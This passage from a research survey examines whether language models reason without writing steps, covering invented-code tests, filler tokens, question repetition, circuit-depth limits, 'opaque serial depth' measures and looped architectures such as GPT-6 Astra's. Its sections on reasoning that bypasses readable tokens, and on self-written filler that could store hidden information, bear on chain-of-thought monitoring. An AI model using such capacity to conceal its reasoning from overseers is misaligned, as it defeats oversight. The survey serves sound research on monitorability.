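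The 64.7% shows why the comparison is needed. Random guessing would get about 50% of these reviews right. Although 60% of the vocabulary had changed, the model could beat chance using the remaining words, without decoding anything. If Fang and colleagues had reported only the 72.3%, the model would have seemed much better at decoding than it was.

Whether the models decoded anything is less clear. Suppose "love" becomes "today" in every review. A model could label a new review positive because most earlier reviews containing "today" were positive, without connecting "today" with "love". This takes one step instead of the two needed to decode the word and then judge the review. The irreversible code removes this clue as well as any way to decode the words, so the difference between the scores can't show which method the models used.

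This explanation fits the largest gain less well. Qwen 2.5 made that gain on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings for a passage, so no single word points to the right label. But if a word occurs in both the passage and the right ending, a consistent code replaces it the same way in both places, and the two copies still match. A model might pick the ending that repeats the most words from the passage, whatever they mean.

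Fang and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which reads a hidden state partway up the model as if it were the last one. At the position just before each replaced word, they compared how highly the model ranked the original word and its replacement as the next token. After several replacements, the deeper layers began to favour the replacement in the reversible version but showed no such trend in the irreversible one. So the model learned where the code words belong, but it could do that without translating them back. Fang and colleagues call the trends weak.

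This test comes closest to the single-pass case of those here, because each example in the prompt pairs a text directly with its label and gives the model no written working to imitate. But the gains show only that models learn something from a consistent code, not that they use the result of one step in the next.

### Familiar symbols with new rules

A tester can also keep the symbols and change what they mean. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* with GSM8k, a well-known set of about 7,000 school word problems. They kept the wording of the problems but gave +, −, × and / new meanings, which were stated in the prompt and differed for each problem. In one of the original problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72. If + meant "add the two numbers, then subtract 2", the answer would be 70.

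They trained four small models, with two to four billion weights, on these altered problems. All four scored 0% when trained to give only the answer, and between 8% and 37% when trained to write out steps first.

Models given the same kind of answer-only training averaged 44% on iGSM, so the zero is not just a general failure to answer directly. A program generates iGSM's problems afresh, so the models can't have memorised them. Guessing may account for part of the 44%, because iGSM uses modular arithmetic, which keeps the answers within a fixed range. But the comparison still suggests that the new meanings were a large part of the difficulty. These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones could well do better.

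In a more revealing experiment from the same paper, the models first wrote a plan of the calculation, listing the numbers and operations but not the results, and then gave an answer. When a program carried out Qwen3-4B's plans using the new meanings, 44% gave the right answer. Only 0.2% of the model's own answers were right, and 42% matched the answers to the original problems.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was reciting answers it had memorised, and it had probably seen GSM8k in training. But the model may instead have calculated the original answers by carrying out its plan with the ordinary meanings of the signs, which is not what the prompt asked for. If a tester changed the 48 to another number, a model that uses ordinary addition would give a new total, while a model that recites would still answer 72.

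Their check for memorised text missed this problem. It puts another problem from the same set in front of the one being tested, which usually makes new material easier for the model to predict and often makes memorised material harder. Qwen3-4B showed signs of memorisation on 28.2% of the original GSM8k problems and on none of the altered ones. The altered set therefore looked clean, but the model kept giving the old answers to it. A check on the text can't rule out interference from old answers or habits. It helps to choose rules for which the familiar answer is always wrong, as it was here, and to count how often the model gives it.

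### Rare languages and long answers

Some tests use rules that are rare rather than invented. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the documentation for five programming languages designed mostly as jokes or puzzles, and asked them to write programs in each. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare looks like a play. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. Models will have seen some Brainfuck, so it is unlikely, but still possible, that they are repeating memorised programs.

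*EsoLang-Bench* tests models on 80 programming problems in Python and in rare languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. The highest score in the rare languages was 11.2%, reached with up to five attempts and feedback from running the code. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved two of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, one of the rare languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. According to the paper's conference abstract, such results suggest that high scores in ordinary languages increasingly come from memorisation.

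Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported very different results for models that could edit files and run code without limit. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The models often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Claude's 1,884-character handwritten attempt failed, so it wrote a Python program that printed 24,500 characters of working Brainfuck.

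When Sharma and colleagues banned this trick, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Claude from 64 to 27. Brainfuck has no variable names, so anyone writing it by hand has to remember what each memory cell holds and which cell the program is pointing to. Python can keep track of both. Much of the original failure therefore came from the difficulty of keeping track of a long program, rather than from not knowing the eight commands.

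Python is also a poor "familiar version" of Brainfuck, since the same problem needs a much longer program in Brainfuck. LINGOLY-TOO makes a fairer comparison because its re-spelled puzzles take the same steps as the originals. All the successful programs took a great deal of writing, so none of this is evidence about single-pass answers. It does show that a low score can be very misleading when a test combines several difficulties.

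### The letter-pair cipher

The cipher in which "oyfjdnisdr" means "think" is a short example of this problem. Each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them in the alphabet, so oy gives t, fj gives h, dn gives i, is gives n and dr gives k. Many pairs have the same midpoint, so the same word can be encoded in several ways. The full example means "Think step by step", and it encodes "step" once as "rtqwainr" and once as "mynzbhhx".

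GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried 20 times to decode another message in this cipher, with the example in the prompt and without writing out any steps. Neither ever succeeded, although Astra did well on several other multi-step questions in the same set.

The message has been public since September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, used it to show how that model reasons in writing. The announcement printed it next to a failed attempt in which a model guessed at word divisions and then asked the user for more rules. Astra failed even though it may have seen the message before, but a correct answer would not have shown whether it had decoded the message or remembered it.

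At least four things could have gone wrong, so we can't conclude that both models are unable to do the calculation in a single pass.

One task is finding the rule. In the written reasoning that OpenAI published, the model started by counting 30 letters in the coded text and 15 in the decoded text, which suggests that each pair of letters stands for one letter. It still had to work out how a pair gives that letter. A model that writes out its reasoning can try an idea, see it fail and try another. In a single pass, it would have to test its ideas at the same time or already know the cipher.

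The models may also have had trouble identifying individual letters. A tokeniser might cut "oyfjdnisdr" into pieces like "oyf", "jd", "nis" and "dr". The model would then have to recall how each piece is spelled before it could find the pairs, and some pairs would be split across two pieces.

For each pair, the model has to turn two letters into numbers, find the midpoint and turn it back into a letter. This chain of steps is short, and a longer message doesn't lengthen it, because no pair depends on any other. A model could in principle work on all the pairs at once, so even a perfect score on a long message would not show that the model had carried out a long chain of dependent steps.

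The length of the answer also matters. The message has 27 letters and a single error makes the reply wrong, so a model could score zero even if it got most of the letters right. If it got each letter right 90% of the time, independently, it would decode the whole message in only 6% of its tries and have a 30% chance of scoring 0 out of 20. At 80% per letter, it would almost certainly score zero. A real model would probably do somewhat better, because it can use its knowledge of English to correct a wrong letter and can look up 8 of the 27 pairs in the example without knowing the rule.

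Easier questions would separate these causes. The questions below, except the ones about spelling and the midpoint of f and j, use pairs that appear in neither the example nor the longer message.

| Question, to be answered without written steps | Right answer | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| What is the third letter of "oyfjdnisdr"? | f | Get at the letters inside a token |
| Which number is midway between 6 and 10? | 8 | Find a midpoint |
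| Which letter is midway between f and j? | h | Turn letters into numbers and back, and find a midpoint |
| The rule, stated in words, then: what does "bj fl hp iq" mean? | film | Do this for four separate pairs |
| The rule, stated in words, then: what does "bjflhpiq" mean? | film | Find the pairs as well |
| Only the "Think step by step" example, then: what does "ck" mean? | g | Find the rule, then apply it once |

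If a model can decode "bj fl hp iq" but not "bjflhpiq", the problem is probably how the text is split into tokens. If it can find the letter between f and j but can't decode "ck" from the example, it probably hasn't found the rule. A model that passes all six tests but fails on the long message is most likely making occasional mistakes that add up over 27 letters. The tester would need many randomly drawn pairs and words of each kind, since random guessing gets a single letter right about once in 26 tries.

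## Making sure no steps are written, and what filler tokens change

Questions like these test whether a model can answer in a single pass only if it writes no steps before it answers. Getting a reasoning model to skip these steps takes some effort.

### How testers stop a model from writing

Many models have a setting that turns their reasoning off. Testers can sometimes get the same effect by writing the start of the reply themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, uses one marker to open its reasoning and another to close it. Brauer and colleagues started its reply with both markers and nothing between them, so the model continued as if it had already finished reasoning.

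The model can still work through the problem in its visible reply, so the prompt has to ask for the answer alone. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave many models maths problems with the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." He first showed them ten other problems, each followed directly by its answer, because models tend to copy the format of the examples they see. With an invented code, ten solved puzzles in the same code might reveal the meanings the model is supposed to look up, so each example needs its own code.

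Greenblatt began Claude's replies with "Answer:" so that the model couldn't write an introduction first. The model could still follow it with an explanation instead of a number. Some developers don't let users begin the model's reply. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, list Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 among the models with this restriction. In such cases Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question, which constrains the reply less.

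Limiting the reply to one token rules out visible steps, but it only works for answers that fit in one token. Baherwani and colleagues test models on products of two four-digit numbers. These products have seven or eight digits and usually take several tokens, so the model produces the last digits in later passes.

Finally, many interfaces report how many reasoning tokens a model used. This count matters most for GPT-6 Astra, which *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested with reasoning effort set to "low". The testers told the model to give the answer "as the very first token of your reply", and the interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 replies collected for one set of experiments. This is good evidence that the model wrote no hidden steps, although outsiders have to trust OpenAI's count.

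Reasoning was harder to rule out with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody outside Google could switch it off. Greenblatt used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. He wrote the start of each reply, showed the model 20 worked examples instead of ten, and marked an answer wrong if OpenRouter returned any reasoning with it. The model might still have sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on. He put the chance that this seriously inflated its scores at a bit under 10%.

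Two results suggest that Gemini 3 Pro did no hidden reasoning. It did about as badly as guessing on questions that chain four facts together, which are easy for a good model that can write out its steps. Its scores also barely changed when Greenblatt raised its output limit from 20 tokens, as one would expect if it had no hidden reasoning to fit in. However, the unusual set-up could equally have lowered its scores.

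Testers who run a model on their own computers avoid this problem because they see every token it produces. They can do this only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the strongest models are not open-weight.

### Early tests of filler tokens

A tester who stops a model from writing steps can still give it extra tokens to process. A row of dots after the zib puzzle adds columns to the grid of hidden states, and attention gives each new column access to the whole puzzle. The dots add no layers, so they allow more parallel computation but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

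Researchers first used filler to find out why written steps help. If they help only because more tokens mean more computation, filler such as dots should help too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced the model's written reasoning with tokens of three dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on some. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

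Most of Lanham and colleagues' questions were poorly suited to testing whether dots help, because even written reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points or lowered it on seven of the eight question sets. The result for algebra word problems is more informative. Written reasoning raised accuracy on those from 28% to 43%, while dots had no effect.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can at least learn to use filler. They trained a tiny model, with four layers and 34 million weights, to determine whether any three items in a list add up, in each digit position, to a number ending in zero. The answer for the list 01, 10, 73, 27 is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

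The model got every problem right with filler dots between the list and the answer, but without them it failed at longer lists, even after five times as much training. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, it reached 94% accuracy with filler.

This problem suits filler unusually well because the model can add the first and second items at one dot and the first and third at another, and neither sum depends on the other. But the model learned to use the dots only after training on written solutions split into independent steps like these. It did not learn from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people write out their reasoning. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

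### What filler does for recent models

Newer models do benefit from filler tokens, even without training aimed at using them. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. He then tried questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The table shows the percentage of right answers and includes Brauer and colleagues' results with equations.

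| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Competition maths | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | Competition maths | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | 45 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two chained facts | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three chained facts | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two chained facts | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three chained facts | 18 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Equations | 31 | 61 |
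| Kimi K2 | Equations | 18 | 36 |

The equations are the closest to an invented code, since the names are nonsense, the numbers are random and the model has to compute every intermediate value from the prompt. Both models roughly doubled their scores with filler tokens. DeepSeek V3 failed more than two thirds of these problems in the plain version but solved most of them when dots followed the question, so a tester who tried only the plain version would have underestimated it.

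Yet DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, which combine six to eight numbers in nested brackets. Its score rose from 17% to 18%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 47% to 59%. The two tests used different prompts as well as different problems, so it is unclear why filler helped DeepSeek V3 so much in only one of them.

Filler also helps GPT-6 Astra. Without it, the model solved 77.1% of a set of competition problems, which left much less room for improvement than earlier models had. Counting to 10 added 2.1 points, counting to 100 added 9.5, counting to 500 added 12.4 and counting to 1,000 added 11.6, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. On a task that required a chain of lookups, Astra already scored 100% without filler, so filler could not raise its score.

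Very long filler can lower accuracy. When Greenblatt made GPT-4.1 read the numbers up to 1,000 before answering arithmetic problems, the model's score fell from 16% to 11%.

### Repeating the question

Greenblatt also tried repeating each question several times in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46% of the arithmetic problems when each appeared once, 55% when each appeared twice and 60% when each appeared ten times. Using up to 40 copies made no further difference.

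Some models benefit from seeing the question repeated but hardly at all from filler. Repetition raised GPT-5.2's score from 25% to 33% in arithmetic and Qwen3-235B's from 32% to 36% in competition maths, while filler added only about one point in each case.

One likely reason is that when a model first reads "mup = zib + 3", it hasn't yet reached the question. In a second copy of the puzzle, the same words come after "what is dax − zib?", so the model can use the question when it processes each definition. It can also read the definitions in a more convenient order, since the first copy of the last definition comes before the second copy of the first definition. Dots come after the question too, but the model has to retrieve the definitions from further back.

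Repeating the question may also help clarify the task, as worked examples do. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, and was given no examples, it scored 64.7% with one copy of the question and 84.7% with five. Some of that gain may come from understanding the task better rather than from extra calculation.

In another test, Greenblatt put all the facts the model needed into tables in the prompt, such as a list of years and the physicists who won the Nobel Prize in each. This makes the task much like using an invented code, because the model only has to find each entry and use it to look up the next. With repetition, Claude Opus 4.5 got every chain of two or three lookups right, and over 75% of chains of four.

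### Checking that the gain comes from extra work

A prompt with filler differs from one without it in several ways, and any of them might change the score. Greenblatt's prompt, for example, told the model that it would get filler tokens "to give you extra space to process the problem". This sentence might have made the model try harder, or suggested that the problem was solvable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% with the sentence but no filler, almost the same as its usual 45.2%, and 50.4% with the filler but no sentence. So the filler itself caused nearly all of the gain.

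In competition maths, dots and mock Latin worked about as well as counting when used as filler for Claude Opus 4.5. Brauer and colleagues likewise got similar gains from dots, numbers and the alphabet with DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when it had to recall one fact and add a number to it. Scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about ten points, though it was still higher than without filler. A scrambled sequence adds as many tokens as an ordered one, so the number of tokens can't be the only thing that matters. An unpredictable sequence may interfere with the model's computation.

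They also put the filler before the question, where it gave no gain. The model's computation at those dots can't use the question, because the question comes later. This fits the idea that filler helps by giving the model somewhere to calculate.

Baherwani and colleagues found a case where filler helped even though the model can't have used the filler positions to work on the question. They kept the filler after the question but blocked its attention to everything before it, so it had no more access to the question than Brauer and colleagues' early dots had. Qwen3-235B still gained from the filler in multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples. Filler also moves the answer further from the question and gives the answer position other tokens to attend to, and one of these changes may have helped.

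The two results come from different models and tasks, so both may be right. The experiments also test slightly different things, because putting dots before the question doesn't change the distance between question and answer. Blocking attention from the filler is the better check, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, and the results for Qwen3-235B were erratic. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten. When the task was to count the variables in a piece of code, every kind of filler helped. Claude Opus 4.5 was steadier, and none of the 17 made it worse. Because results can vary this much, a tester who tries one kind of filler and sees no gain can't conclude that the model is unable to use filler.

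Filler can also change how a model replies. Qwen3.5-397B usually got 90.6% of the multiplications right, but fell to nearly zero after lists of animals, fruits or colours. It was writing long replies instead of short answers, so the low score doesn't measure how well it multiplies. A similar change may explain why Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems when he added filler, since he counted any reply with reasoning as wrong.

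Leaving out such replies can produce the opposite error. In Baherwani and colleagues' comparison of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain by far the most from filler, rising from 62% to 92% in arithmetic. But they could not write the start of its replies, and they warn that selection effects may distort results from such models. Their margins of error are consistent with about 400 usable replies out of 1,000 problems without filler, and only about 80 with it. If the model kept to the required format mainly on easy problems, much of the gain could come from which problems were left. Testers should therefore report how many replies broke the rules and compare scores on the same problems.

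### Is it still a single pass?

If the tester supplies the filler, the software can send the question and the dots through the layers together, and the first token the model produces is the answer. Greenblatt counts this as a single forward pass because no intermediate value has been written as a token and fed back into the model, and it meets the definition of a single-pass answer.

A model with 300 extra columns can do far more computation before it answers than one that must answer straight after the question mark. Calling both scores "single-pass" would hide a difference as large as the one between 31% and 61%. It is clearer to use "single-pass" alone only for a question that appears once and without filler, and to say "single-pass with filler" or "single-pass with repeats" otherwise. Both versions include a few fixed words before the answer, such as "Answer:", so these don't need a label.

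When a model writes filler tokens itself before answering, the answer is no longer the first token it produces, so its score is not single-pass. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write such filler, and it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy with equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. The model could in principle vary these tokens to store information about the puzzle. It can't do this if every reply contains exactly the same dots, but a tester has to check that they all do.

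## How many dependent steps fit in one pass

Filler tokens add columns to the grid of hidden states but leave the number of layers unchanged. Each layer works on all the columns at once, and the layers run one after another. When a model with 60 layers processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it applies a layer to a hidden state 60,000 times, but no piece of information goes through more than 60 layers on its way to the answer.

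Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It can be much smaller than the total number of operations. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions. One person has to do them in sequence, but four people can do them in three rounds: each adds a pair, then two of them add the four results in pairs, and one adds the last two. If each addition involves only two numbers, more people can't reduce the number of rounds below three. In a transformer, extra columns and attention heads allow more work in parallel, but only extra layers allow more rounds.

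### What the theorems rule out

Computer scientists study limits of this kind with circuits, networks of simple gates whose wires never loop back. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that threshold circuits can compute anything a given transformer computes in one pass, without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Longer inputs need more gates, but the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The proof assumes that the model has the same layers for inputs of any length, and that the precision of its numbers, in bits, grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens that means about 20 bits, which is close to what models use in practice.

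A prompt might describe five cups in a row, with a ball under one of them, and then list swaps such as 2 with 5 and 1 with 3. Theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers is enough to track the ball through lists of every length, though nobody had proved this when Merrill and Sabharwal published their result. If the theorists are right, every transformer fails on a long enough list unless it writes out intermediate steps.

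Some other long chains need fewer sequential steps than they have lines. If every line of a zib-like puzzle multiplies the previous value by one number and adds another, a model can merge all the lines into one, just as it could merge the definitions of mup and dax into 2z + 1. The result is always a sum of products of numbers from the prompt, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply and add lists of any length. The same depth is therefore enough for ten lines or ten thousand.

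Written steps remove the limit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, if it first writes roughly T tokens. The model writes the value of each gate in turn, so in each pass it only has to find that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens and do one small operation. The proof lets the hidden states get slightly longer as the input grows, but the precision of their numbers can stay fixed. Without written steps, a model with fixed precision is more limited than in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, and can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

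These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't show that a model must fail at ten swaps. A fixed depth can be any size, and a big enough table of answers solves any finite set of puzzles. The depth that the cup puzzle needs also grows very slowly with the number of swaps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so a model could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and combine 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer model could complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps.

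*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has asked experts on circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. He says they agree so far that a limit on depth rules out little unless the limit is very low. A proof that some transformer can do a calculation shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

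### Eight hops in three rounds

Merging also works for invented codes. Suppose a prompt gives a table that sends each of ten letters to another letter, as in the first row below, and asks where A ends up after eight hops. Following the table one hop at a time gives the path A, D, H, E, B, G, J, I, F, so the answer is F. This takes eight lookups, each of which depends on the one before.

A faster way is to work out where every letter goes after two hops, then apply that table twice to get four hops, and apply the four-hop table twice to get eight.

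| Starting from | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hop (given) | D | G | G | H | B | C | J | E | F | I |
| After 2 hops | H | J | J | E | G | G | I | B | C | F |
| After 4 hops | B | F | F | G | I | I | C | J | J | G |
| After 8 hops | F | I | I | C | J | J | F | G | G | C |

For example, two hops take A to H, and two more take H to B, so four hops take A to B. Filling in the three lower rows takes 30 lookups instead of eight, but the ten lookups within each row don't depend on each other, so a model can do them at the same time. Each further round doubles the distance, and ten rounds cover 1,024 hops. To cover 13 hops, the model could combine the rows for eight hops, four hops and one.

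Attention can do these lookups. A query for D from the column that holds "A goes to D" matches the column that holds "D goes to H", and attention copies the H back to the first column. But a column can't use anything to its right, and when the entries are in alphabetical order, the entry for D is to the right of the entry for A. Five of the ten lookups in the first round need an entry to the right.

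Repeating the table solves this problem, because every entry in a second copy can read the whole first copy, and every entry in a third copy can read the two-hop results in the second. Columns above filler dots could store such results too. Filler adds no layers, but it could let a model handle a longer chain by giving it room for a method that needs fewer rounds, provided the model has learned that method.

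In 2024, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky studied a task that avoids the problem of order. The model reads a string of letters and starts from the last one. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the same letter and then moves to the letter just after it. In "c a b a c b a", the first hop from the final "a" leads to the second "c", and the next hop leads to the first "a". Hops never lead to the right, so a column always has access to what it needs.

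They proved that a transformer can make k hops with about log₂ k + 2 layers, and that the number of layers has to grow at about this rate, assuming a widely accepted conjecture about parallel computing and a limit on the model's width. When they trained small transformers on chains of up to 16 hops, each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could follow. Training can therefore find a method of this kind, at least in small models trained only on this task. As He and colleagues argued, information can travel only one step per layer, but one such step can cover many hops.

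### Chains of remembered facts

Yao and colleagues got a very different result when the model had to remember the facts. They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The models needed linearly more layers and exponentially more training data as the number of hops grew. A training curriculum reduced the data requirement but did not eliminate it.

Three chain lengths are not many for estimating a growth rate, although Yao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why the depth has to grow. We also can't infer from small models trained on artificial data how many layers a large language model uses for each hop.

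The difference from the letter table probably comes from where the information is. Doubling needs all of a table's entries to be in hidden states at the same time. This is true of a table in the prompt, where every entry has its own columns, but facts in the weights have no columns. A layer can supply the name of John Lennon's spouse only once "John Lennon" is in the hidden state, so a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" must find Lennon first.

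A model could avoid the first step by memorising the combined facts during training, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hops. If every person in the data has ten kinds of relation to other people, there are ten one-hop questions about each person, 100 two-hop questions and 10,000 four-hop questions.

Invented codes are somewhere between these cases. With the letter table, the model needs only a general ability to look things up. In the zib puzzle, it also has to remember sums, such as 4 + 3 = 7. A tester could make doubling harder by having every step depend on an irregular fact from training, such as an element's atomic number, but then some of the combined facts may also be in the training text.

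### Counting operations instead of layers

Layers are a rough unit of depth, because each layer contains many operations and models differ in what they put in one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. For a single-pass answer, it covers everything between the prompt and the answer.

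They imagine rewriting the network as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Many circuits compute the same function f, so the definition takes the shallowest:

depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The number of gates may be at most polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without this limit, a huge lookup table could compute the function at a depth no greater than the size of the input, much as Block's machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply.

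Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Operations, in order | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights (1), add them in pairs (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
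| Output | Multiply four values by weights (1), add them in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

The network does 47 operations (24 multiplications, 15 additions and eight uses of ReLU), but the longest chain in which each operation depends on the previous one has only nine.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

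where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the bound is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. The model has 62 layers, which works out at a little over 180 operations per layer. The number is high because each hidden state contains 5,376 numbers. Adding up that many products in pairs takes 13 rounds, and every layer has to do several sums of this size one after another.

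Gemma's bound of 11,662 counts serial operations, so it overstates how many steps of reasoning fit in one pass. Fetching the value of zib alone takes a whole attention step, which consists of dozens of these operations. The bound may also be too high because a shallower circuit for the same model may exist. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate of only about 400 serial operations for GPT-3, although GPT-3 has 96 layers and Gemma has 62. The two figures evidently count different units, so they can't be used to tell which model is deeper.

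Filler tokens add little depth under this formula. Suppose a puzzle has 60 tokens and a tester adds 300 dots. The grid of hidden states becomes six times as wide, but the 20 log₂ T term rises only from about 118 to about 170. Those 52 extra operations increase the total of roughly 11,440 by less than half a percent, and attention uses them only to add up values from more positions.

A recurrent network, by contrast, passes a hidden state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that its depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. A row of dots would therefore allow a longer chain of steps as well as more work in parallel.

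*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) develops NLS depth, a version of the measure that specifies which outputs count as readable. A model's tokens count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people understand, and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the type of data the tokens represent. Ordinary later training doesn't disqualify the tokens, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to follow. A full-bandwidth transformer, which carries a hidden state from one pass to the next alongside each token, has a much greater NLS depth because the hidden state bypasses the readable tokens.

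This question doesn't arise for a single-pass answer because the model writes no tokens before it. For ordinary transformers, the two measures then differ mainly in which gates they allow. Sheffield and colleagues accept any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. They find that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. If these models have become much better at unwritten reasoning over that time, added depth probably isn't the only reason.

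### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gains depth without adding weights by repeating some of its layers. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, has two layers, then four that it can repeat, then two more. Its hidden states go through 132 layers at 32 loops and 260 at 64. Later models have used fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives four for Ouro and two for Loopie, which had 20 billion weights and was the largest published looped model in July 2026. Repeating a layer takes as much computation as running a new one, so the direct saving is in the memory needed for weights.

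Repeating a layer is more restrictive than adding one, because the repeated layer has the same weights and can't specialise in the later steps of a problem. But repeating layers may help with chains of remembered facts. Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse in layer 8 and the fact about who performed "Imagine" in layer 10. In an ordinary transformer, "Lennon" reaches the hidden state only after layer 10, too late for layer 8 to use it, so the model needs a second copy of the spouse fact in a later layer. A looped model can look the fact up when it runs layer 8 again. The same applies to remembered sums, so looping could help with the zib puzzle too.

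A model's loops can also affect how depth grows from token to token. In most looped models, each loop at a new token reads what the same loop produced at earlier tokens. Some designs save memory by reusing storage. If a model makes ten loops but has storage for only five, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 can then read loop 6's result and continue from there, so the chain grows by about five loops with every token. In a model like this, filler dots could add serial depth. But to get this extra depth on a prompt, the software would have to process the tokens one at a time, which is much slower than processing them together.

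### How deep is GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI has not published Astra's design. According to Kahn (2026), only part of the model is looped, and the company said it would give more details later. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific statement so far in an X post on 2 September (TNW, 2026), replying to the first reports about looping. He wrote that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

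A computation graph shows which operations feed into which, so its depth should roughly equal serial depth. Pachocki did not say how he counted it, or whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole reply. If he meant a whole reply, his statement would be hard to reconcile with a graph that gets deeper with every token, as in the storage-saving design. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra would have at most 200, counting a repeated layer each time it runs.

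*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops for Astra, because a looped model probably has fewer separate layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. A model with half of GPT-4's layers could run them four times and have exactly twice GPT-4's depth. The guess is less certain if only part of the model is looped. Greenblatt, quoted in the same article, points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true if Astra had an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI currently sets low.

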